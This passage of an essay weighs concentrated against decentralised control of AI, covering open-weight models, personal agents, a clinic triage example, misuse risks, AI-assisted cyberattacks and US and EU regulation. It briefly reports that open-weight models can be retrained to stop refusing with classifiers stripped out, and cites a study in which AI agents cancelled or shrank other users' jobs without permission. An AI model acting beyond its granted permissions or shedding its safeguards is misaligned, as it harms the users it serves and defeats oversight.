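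Adoption may also be slow, especially in armies, which have good reason to be careful with autonomous weapons. The Department of War gave itself about six months just to remove one supplier's models. Most of the military coups that Forethought describes require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous systems, so caution would give people time to develop safeguards. However, a war could push armies to deploy these systems sooner, and someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might secretly build weapons without waiting for the armed forces to adopt them. Slow adoption would only delay the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment, unless people used the time to strengthen their institutions.

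Nobody has a well-founded probability for any of this, and that is the hardest objection to answer. Forethought calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but gives no figure. Past coups are a poor guide because all of them needed human supporters. Multiplying the chances of each step doesn't help much either. If each of the five steps in the Prometheus scenario had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. At 70% per step it would be 17%, and at 30% only 0.2%. We have no reliable evidence for choosing between these numbers, and there are many other routes to a coup.

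Buying military AI from several suppliers and auditing it independently would be sensible even if the probability were 0.2%, because these measures also guard against ordinary faults and price rises. The case against a single national AI project depends more on that probability, since merging the laboratories might make their weights harder to steal and give them less reason to race.

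## What would change if more people could author AI-enabled work?

Having several suppliers and independent auditors makes a seizure of power harder, but it doesn't let the clinic change its own triage system. Some writers also want more people to be able to make such changes. They all object to a few companies controlling AI, but disagree about whether everyone else should have the models, the means to do research, their own data, or just good tools.

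### What the advocates want to spread

In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, compares today's AI to the mainframes of the 1960s. IBM and others built huge, expensive computers, which many on the left hated as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian "hardware hackers" wanted small, cheap machines instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak would like AI to become similarly decentralised, but concedes that it is heading the other way, because models improve with more computing power, data and electricity. He argues that people and legislators can nonetheless decide that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He also doubts that a society could centralise AI first and share it out later, since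 revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes.

The personal computer is a mixed precedent. It freed people from depending on whoever ran the mainframe, but most buyers ended up using Microsoft's operating system on Microsoft's terms.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is more concerned about research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he responds to the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. He thinks Anthropic's real mistake was to assume that the decision was its own to make. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best systems only if a few companies let them. His remedy is a research commons, a shared institution with its own large computers and models, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push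 its researchers towards methods the laboratories had overlooked. His main precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. However, sharing a protocol costs almost nothing, while Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

Alex Komoroske, who runs the start-up Common Tools, accepts that a few companies may have to build the models. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, a 2025 reply to an essay by Sam Altman, he argues that the danger comes from combining those models with everything they remember about their users. A provider that holds both can keep people from leaving and gradually steer them towards whatever makes it money. On a slide in a talk of the same name, Komoroske describes the result as "Not your agent. A double agent." He wants people to own their memories and let any model they choose use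 them.

Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and runs fellowships, makes the most general case in *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*. The paper combines several older arguments. It takes from Hayek the idea that competition discovers facts nobody knew beforehand, and from John Stuart Mill the idea that fallible people need rivals to correct them. It also takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi the claim that much knowledge can't be put into words, and concludes that no central authority could ever gather that knowledge, even with AI. This conclusion is too strong, since AI already learns some of it. That objection doesn't affect Mill's argument, because a well-informed central authority can still be wrong. Nor does it affect the paper's argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited America in the 1830s and thought that people who ran their own townships became better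 at making decisions.

Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns* reports that in February 2026 Altman called it "disastrously bad" to concentrate AI in one company or country, even for safety, and wanted to "heavily democratise" it. He accepted that people would do things with it that OpenAI might not like. In a later podcast interview, quoted by News Anyway, he described the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty". But he mostly offers to spread access to AI, and OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models. It did publish two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first in years according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*.

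### Personal agents: Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are personal agents that keep working on a task after the user has closed the app. They can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. Muse has a free version. Dots originally required a $100-a-month plan, but OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

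Someone who could never afford an assistant can now have an AI agent compare insurance policies or chase a refund. The user decides what the work is for, which is one part of authorship, and can also set some limits. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) describes custom rules and approval requirements for Dots, and a permissions system for Muse that separates reading from making changes.

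The user has much less power to alter the system or take it elsewhere. Each agent runs on a cloud computer that the provider supplies. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, which had powered Dots at launch. Many users benefited because this helped make the lower price possible, but OpenAI made the choice. Third parties can also limit what an agent does. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

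Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* questioned OpenAI's claim that users of an earlier agent were "always in control". An agent that reads someone's email also handles information about their family and employer, who never agreed to it. If the clinic's receptionist connected a Dot to the clinic's inbox, it would handle information about patients who never agreed to it either.

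### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and the Linux Foundation.

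The signatories argue that open weights let a business or hospital build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, keep control of its data, and avoid dependence on one provider. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

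Many of the signatories would profit from open-weight models. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them. Ollama and LM Studio make software for running models locally, and Unsloth makes tools for training them further. How OpenAI and Google would benefit is less obvious, since both sell closed models, but signing did not require them to publish any weights.

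Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post on Anthropic's website explaining why, Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agreed that they give customers more control and help competition in at least some uses, but not that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

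These measures would leave the clinic free to use an open model, but they could make the best available one worse. Amodei says that distillation brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. If his first two measures worked, open models would probably fall further behind unless American or European developers published better ones. The security benefits might justify that. It would also help Anthropic, which, like Nvidia, has an interest in the outcome.

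### Running a model on the clinic's own computer

The most direct way to gain authorship is to download a model's weights and run them. Memory usually limits which models a person can run. A model with 30 billion weights, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on a good office computer with room for the model's working memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at each step, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to store all of them.

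Ready-made products now handle much of the setup. MacStories describes one from the AI company Perplexity that runs a version of the open-weight model Qwen on the user's Mac, preferably with at least 36 gigabytes of memory. The data stays on the machine, though the product can, with permission, use cloud models for tasks such as browsing the web.

If the clinic ran its triage this way, no provider could read its patients' messages, withdraw the model or change it overnight. The clinic would still depend on the developer for the model's original training, including any faults in it, and for better versions. It would also depend on a chipmaker when its computer wore out. The clinic would have to notice and fix errors itself, such as the model misreading a new drug's name, whereas a provider that found such an error could correct it for every customer.

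### Training it further

The clinic could also change how the model behaves. It would collect past cases, each with the patient's description and the doctors' eventual decision, and adjust the weights until the model became more likely to give the doctors' answer. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so people often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds a small correction,

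W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. Only these need training.

The clinic would then no longer depend on the developer's idea of good triage, such as how much weight to give to a patient's living alone. Much of the model's medical knowledge would still come from the developer. The correction also fits only the model it was made for, so the clinic should keep its training cases to repeat the process when a better model comes out.

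A single clinic can author a triage system more easily than it can find out whether the system is safe. Suppose the clinic tests its adjusted model on ten real emergencies that it did not use in training, and the model catches all ten. The true share of emergencies it misses could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. If 20 similar clinics pooled 200 such emergencies and the model caught them all, that upper limit would fall to 1.5%.

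### Taking the memory elsewhere

Komoroske's proposal would suit a clinic that doesn't want to run a model. An AI service's memory of a customer is usually stored separately from the model's weights, as notes and records that the service adds to each request. Another company's model could use the same notes, so the clinic could keep its records, triage rules and past corrections in its own database and send a model only what each case required.

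The clinic could then change providers without starting again. Komoroske thinks a right to export data is not enough, because true ownership also means nobody else can see or analyse the data without permission. That is hard to achieve on someone else's computer, since the model has to process the patient's message in some form. Special chips can shut out the computer's owner, but then the clinic has to trust whoever designed the chips. The provider would also still control the model and could weaken it between requests.

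### Payment for data

People whose work or records help to train a model could receive a fee, a royalty each time someone uses it, or a share of revenue that a group negotiates for them. One voice-over artist already makes nearly $5,000 a month by renting her voice to AI companies after one day of recording, according to a December 2026 headline in Fortune. Others have been paid only after going to court. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

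Unlike a distinctive voice, one clinic's records have many substitutes. Suppose 100,000 clinics each pay $500 a month for a triage service, and the provider returns 5% of that revenue to them in exchange for their data. Each clinic would get $300 a year and remain just as dependent on the provider. If all the clinics bargained together, they could threaten to withhold future data and might win a higher payment and a say over the triage rules. They would have less power over a model that had already learned from their records.

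### A model that clinics own together

Clinics could also share a model. If 200 of them together bought 16 chips at $40,000 each, enough to run a model as large as Kimi K3, the chips would cost each clinic $3,200. Three engineers on $150,000 a year would add $2,250 per clinic annually, plus servers and electricity. The clinics could pool their test cases and would no longer depend on a company's commercial priorities. They would still need someone else's open-weight model, because they could not afford to train their own, and each clinic would have only one vote in 200.

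Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* is sceptical of community-run AI. It argues that it is unclear who counts as the community, and that activists and professionals are the most likely to attend meetings. It also argues that shared models need money, computers and common standards, which voluntary groups struggle to provide, and that these models will never match those of the leading laboratories. Taxes could fund a public model, but a clinic using it would then depend on the government.

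The essay argues that power over how people use AI is better divided among existing bodies. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could reject a product. The essay draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries. The people who bore the consequences made the rules, and they noticed violations during their ordinary work. Doctors are in a similar position, since they find out when a patient an AI model sent home comes back sicker. One reader replied that experts whose jobs are under threat may call a technology unsafe to protect themselves. That is a good reason to have more than one such body and to include patients.

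### What can one person achieve with AI?

The case for authorship is stronger if people can do good work without a large organisation behind them. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Employees spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

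The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 791 employees and 550 proposals. The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group.

| Group | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Average proposal beats this share of those by people working alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 50% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 60% |
| Alone with AI | 0.37 | 64% |
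| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 65% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, and the small difference could be due to chance. AI also helped people work outside their own specialism. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals. The benefit came mostly from better ideas, and human judgment remained useful for choosing among them.

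The participants were experienced professionals, and those using AI had an hour's training and a list of recommended prompts. The judges scored proposals, not finished products. Later research suggests that how people use AI matters too. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI. The AI Worked* (2026) cites a field experiment with 388 employees at the clothing company Gap, in which one procedure for drafting together with AI was associated with worse documents.

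The main limitation for this debate is that the Procter & Gamble employees had access to AI without authorship, since the company chose the problems and the tool ran a closed model through Microsoft's cloud. The experiment is good evidence that access makes individuals more capable, but it did not test whether they would do better still if they could alter the model.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many people alter or host models. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve a whole hospital while another sits unused on a student's laptop. Models that run offline also leave little trace, which is part of their appeal. The total is probably tiny compared with the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT each month.

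### Does scale still favour the centre?

Barak, Konwinski and Komoroske concede that large companies will probably keep the best models. Large companies also have a cost advantage. If the clinic's AI spends one minute on each of 40 patients a day, its computer is busy less than 3% of the time. A provider that keeps its machines busy half the time can spread the cost of each one over about 18 times as much work. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership also brings gains from coordination, though Goldfarb replies that AI can also strengthen independent businesses.

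The quality gap matters more for some tasks than for others. A clinic that uses an open model for triage loses little if a better model exists elsewhere, as long as its own can reliably recognise a possible heart attack. In a lawsuit, a cyberattack or a price war, an opponent's better model can decide the outcome, so even a few months' lag could be damaging. Spreading authorship can therefore protect people's control over their own work without doing much to balance power between them and the largest companies.

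One Techdirt reader objected, more pessimistically, that people had utopian hopes for the early internet too, and it still produced the big technology companies. Konwinski's open protocols did not prevent this, because a few companies came to dominate the services built on top of them. The same could happen with personal agents. Even if anyone could download a good model, most people might still use it through Meta or OpenAI.

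### What if most people keep the default?

Most of the methods above take time and skill, and many people will not bother. The technology writer Anil Dash (2026) observes that people often use technology that conflicts with their values, as they did with social media. He attributes this partly to platforms, which can force tools on people or add them without people noticing. Defaults matter even for people who do use the settings. Engadget found that Muse allowed Meta by default to use people's interactions to improve its AI.

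Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* draws on Tocqueville's fear that people could become so comfortable that they lose their will. Doctors who had stopped thinking about triage, for example, would gain little from a right to change the triage rules.

A common reply is that the option to leave protects even people who never use it. Suppose a provider makes $40 a month from each customer and could make $42 by worsening its terms. The change is profitable only if fewer than about 5% of customers would leave over it, so a small, alert minority could protect everyone else. Republican philosophers such as Pettit would add that an easy exit reduces the provider's power over people even if they never leave.

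The reply holds only if customers notice the change, which is difficult when a provider hides it, and have somewhere better to go. Open weights help with the second condition because nobody can withdraw them once they are out. Amodei sees that as a danger, but it also means that a provider always has to offer something better than a model its customers could run themselves or rent from another host. This protection weakens as the published models age, unless developers keep releasing new ones.

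The third condition is that the provider treats all its customers alike. A provider that can tell which customers are likely to leave can offer them better terms than everyone else. Engadget reports that OpenAI does not train on data from business customers' Dots by default, but may train on data from personal plans, depending on the user's settings. The difference may have other causes, such as companies' legal duties. But a large company with its own lawyers and engineers can credibly threaten to leave, and a two-doctor clinic on a personal plan may get no benefit from that threat. A rule requiring providers to offer every customer the same data terms would extend the protection to the clinic, even if neither doctor ever opened the settings.

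## Can control be spread without spreading the means of mass harm?

With an open-weight model, the clinic no longer depends on its provider's decisions. But anyone else can also download the model and use it without the provider's safeguards, including people who want to steal the clinic's records or do much worse. Some people therefore argue that a few careful companies should control the most dangerous capabilities, even if that leaves everyone else dependent on them.

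### Amodei's case for restriction

Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that very few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague has probably trained for years and has a career to lose. Angry, unstable people rarely have that skill or patience. A model that guided them through the whole process would give them a specialist's ability without a specialist's reasons for restraint.

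He worries most about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments have to reach large numbers of people quickly. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. If 100 people were determined to attempt a biological attack, and each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10%. If AI tripled each person's chance, the total would rise to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small increase in each person's chance could matter a great deal.

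Sceptics first told Amodei that the information needed for a biological attack was already on Google, and later that models could not help with the whole process. He thinks better models have made both objections out of date. He gives more weight to the objection that people may not do what AI makes possible. A biological attack could take months and infect the attacker, which might deter many violent people. He considers this weak protection, because one person who is not deterred could kill millions.

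Some safeguards don't involve AI models. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material filled a test order for a dangerous sequence. He supports compulsory screening of orders for genetic material, in addition to safeguards on models. Unlike those safeguards, screening works whichever model an attacker has used.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous answers about biology, and for some models they account for nearly 5% of running costs. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, so Amodei doubts that companies will keep using them voluntarily. With an open-weight model, even a legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because anyone who runs the weights can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing.

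Nobody can recall released weights either. When Anthropic learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, it could repair them for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish one, there is a strong argument for testing models before publishing them and for waiting when the tests are unclear. The argument for never publishing is weaker, because a year of experience with the closed version should reveal a lot about the danger.

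Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In January he mainly wanted laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. In June, writing for Anthropic, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory testing and government power to block releases. On 30 November he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes making companies wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that the government could stop a model's training if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Amodei still opposes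 a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

He does not think the people who hold the models deserve blind trust. In the January essay, he worries more about AI being used to seize power than about lone attackers using it. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

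### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the best public evidence of misuse so far. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking software, originally made to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

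The warning supports the case for restriction, because no provider can cut off an attacker who runs an open model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity data, but a skilled attacker may be able to put some of it back. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models. The illegal resellers weaken the case for restriction, since they show that criminals can use a model even when its weights are secret.

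The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or misused accounts. Basic precautions would therefore stop many of these attacks. But a clinic with two doctors may not have taken them, and attackers with cheap AI can target many more small organisations.

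The annual figures are less alarming than the November warning. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant. The year before, it handled 429, 204 of them nationally significant, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025). Unless the agency changed how it counts, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half in the year before the autumn rise. That rise covers only about three months, which is too short to show a lasting trend.

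Attackers' capabilities are changing quickly, however. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months previously, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026). In early December another NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warned that frontier models change the risk for all organisations. Few attackers had such models in the autumn, so attacks may become worse than those seen then once open models catch up.

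### When every user has an agent

Spreading control can also cause harm that nobody intends. If each of the clinic's patients has a personal agent, all the agents may compete for the same few appointments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted different things from a shared resource that could not fully satisfy them all. It compared a single agent that served everyone with a team that had one agent per user, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

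The single agent did better in all four environments. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

| Shared task | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs on a shared computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Software repairs before a release deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
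| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | Share of cases handled successfully | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth environment, where people ordered food or booked trips together, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often.

On the computing budget, many of the teams' agents did nothing. As teams grew from four users to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents based on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group could hide unfair treatment of some members.

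The clinic in the experiment was fully booked, so each urgent patient needed a slot already given to a routine patient. A case succeeded only if the urgent patient was seen on time and the displaced patient got another appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded in 57% of cases, compared with 93% for the single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the team succeeded in 93% and the single agent in 97%. For that model, most of the problem was that no single agent had all the facts. Opus 5's agents more often had the facts but booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else.

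Opus 5's team did much better when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The team then succeeded in 95.3% of cases, more than its single agent had, though a single agent with the same instructions might also have improved. In the group orders, one agent often placed the order before reading a user's request that had already been sent. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

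These results are better evidence for common procedures than for concentrated ownership. The experiment varied the number of agents, and all the agents in a team could run on one provider's model. The clinic could write the booking rules and require every patient's agent to follow them. The results are more worrying for agents that meet on the open internet, where there may be no authority that can set rules for them. The study is limited because AI models helped write the scenarios, which deliberately put users in competition, and Claude models judged some of the behaviour without a check against human judgments.

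Another problem with identical agents is that they may all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, presumably because the agents stopped crowding onto the same resource, and 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received. This small experiment suggests that groups of agents sometimes need more variety as well as better rules.

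### What defenders and researchers gain

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it to protect others. In a pilot, the UK government's Project DROMOS used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws (techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*). In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against AI-driven attacks, but thinks this will take time (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

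Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal benefits. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the clinic's software supplier has to find many, repair them and persuade every customer to update. The NCSC sees a widening gap between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security. Open models let a small supplier search its own code without asking permission, but the search is of little use if the supplier has nobody to repair the flaws.

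Falling prices limit how long any restriction can last. At the rate of decline Epoch AI estimated, a cyberattack that only a well-funded group can afford today could be affordable for ordinary criminals in two years. Chinese developers could also catch up. Amodei himself thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them.

A temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Software companies can repair many flaws in weeks, so a six-month delay is valuable. New vaccines, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment usually take much longer. This is a problem for Amodei's argument, because a short delay would achieve least against biological threats, the danger he fears most. Restrictions on dangerous biology would have to last for years, and outside the leading laboratories they would depend on other countries and controls over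 materials.

Independent researchers can also find faults that a developer misses. If each researcher had a 5% chance of finding a particular fault, ten working independently would have a 40% chance of finding it between them, and 100 would have a 99% chance. Marciniak warns that university groups without large computers often cannot reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models, and argues that they should have enough public computing capacity to do so without depending on those companies. But many of these researchers need only secure access to a model, not a copy they can pass on. If they find a dangerous fault in weights that are already public, the developer cannot remove it from other people's copies.

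### Arrangements that address both dangers

Most of what the clinic wants from authorship requires no dangerous capability. Using a model that contains no information about weapons, it can still set triage rules, keep its records and choose when to update. Governments could therefore restrict a short list of capabilities and leave people free to control everything else. Dangerous capabilities are easier to separate from useful ones in some subjects than in others. A model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding flaws in it, so removing the dangerous skill would remove much of the useful one.

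*Staged access* gives a new model first to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and later to everyone else. This reduces misuse while it lasts, but it gives the provider more power, because the provider decides who gets access and when. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November until it became better at detecting misuse. Published criteria, a fixed date for reviewing each restriction, and appeals to someone outside the company would make such decisions less arbitrary. A firm that makes record-keeping software for clinics, for example, could then get access by meeting the criteria, even if it had no connections at Anthropic.

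*Several independent suppliers* would let a hospital keep working when one of them withdrew its service. If two suppliers each failed on 1% of days and their failures were unrelated, both would be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If both relied on the same cloud company and it failed on 0.5% of days, both would be down nearly two days a year. Having more suppliers can make misuse worse, because an attacker can pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so all the suppliers would need to meet a common minimum standard.

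*Outside evaluators* can find out what a company would rather not announce, and can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. In his November essay, Amodei calls for evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this but says laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also fears that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law alongside the one it already used. Evaluators do very little to limit a company's power if the company can dismiss them or if they are not allowed to publish bad news.

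*Published rules with a right of appeal* would help customers whom a provider restricts by mistake. Marciniak thinks private power over an important service is most dangerous when the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Rules and appeals address the last two problems. They could also help attackers probe for gaps, but a provider can explain what it forbids without explaining exactly how it detects violations. For example, it can tell the clinic that it has restricted questions about infectious diseases, which the clinic needs to know, without disclosing the classifier's threshold.

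*Portability*, the ability to move records and settings to a rival, weakens a provider's hold on its customers and gives attackers little they don't already have. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose combining portability with agents that users control. They argue that this requires public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, along with common technical standards and market regulation.

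*Public computing* could provide some of that access. A public centre might run powerful models for hospitals and universities, check who was using them and keep the weights secure. It could also host a research commons like the one Konwinski proposes. Existing providers would have less power because users could go elsewhere, but the government would become a provider too. An independent board and a legal right to challenge a refusal would make it harder for ministers to exclude critics.

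*Decentralisation within constitutional limits* is a broader idea, in which many bodies hold power over AI and each has rules it cannot break. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, with checks among all four. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. In practice, a regional health authority might set triage rules, a national law might forbid help with biological weapons, and a court might hear complaints about both. Another check that would fit this approach is Amodei's suggestion in June that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Such arrangements depend on working courts and elections, as *The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges.

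| Arrangement | Does it limit the provider's arbitrary power? | Does it limit misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access for vetted users | No, unless outsiders can review who gets in | Yes, until similar models become widely available |
| Several independent suppliers | Yes, if customers can switch and the suppliers do not share a weak point | No, unless all of them meet a minimum standard |
| Outside evaluators | Partly, if they can publish and the company cannot dismiss them | Yes, if someone can act on what they find |
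| Published rules and appeals | Yes, if an independent body decides the appeals | Very little |
| Portability | Yes, by making it easier to leave | No |
| Public computing | Yes, though it gives the government more power | Partly, because the operator can vet users |
| Decentralisation within constitutional limits | Yes, where courts and elections work | Partly, if every body has to enforce the same limits on dangerous capabilities |

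Each arrangement has a gap that another can fill. For example, outside evaluators could decide when staged access should end, and portability would let customers benefit from having several suppliers. None of these arrangements would stop someone from misusing dangerous weights that were already public.

### What the law requires

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect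 at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. They weaken companies' control over information, and the protection for whistleblowers matters because outsiders have learned about unreleased models largely from employees. But the laws concern catastrophic risks, so they would probably not help the clinic if a provider changed its triage model without telling anyone.

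The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work well against a closed model but could not retrieve downloaded weights. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so it will carry duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. Marciniak points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, so a customer cannot simply bring a Charter claim against a provider over a business decision.

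Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have licensed independent organisations to assess developers, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes.
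- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
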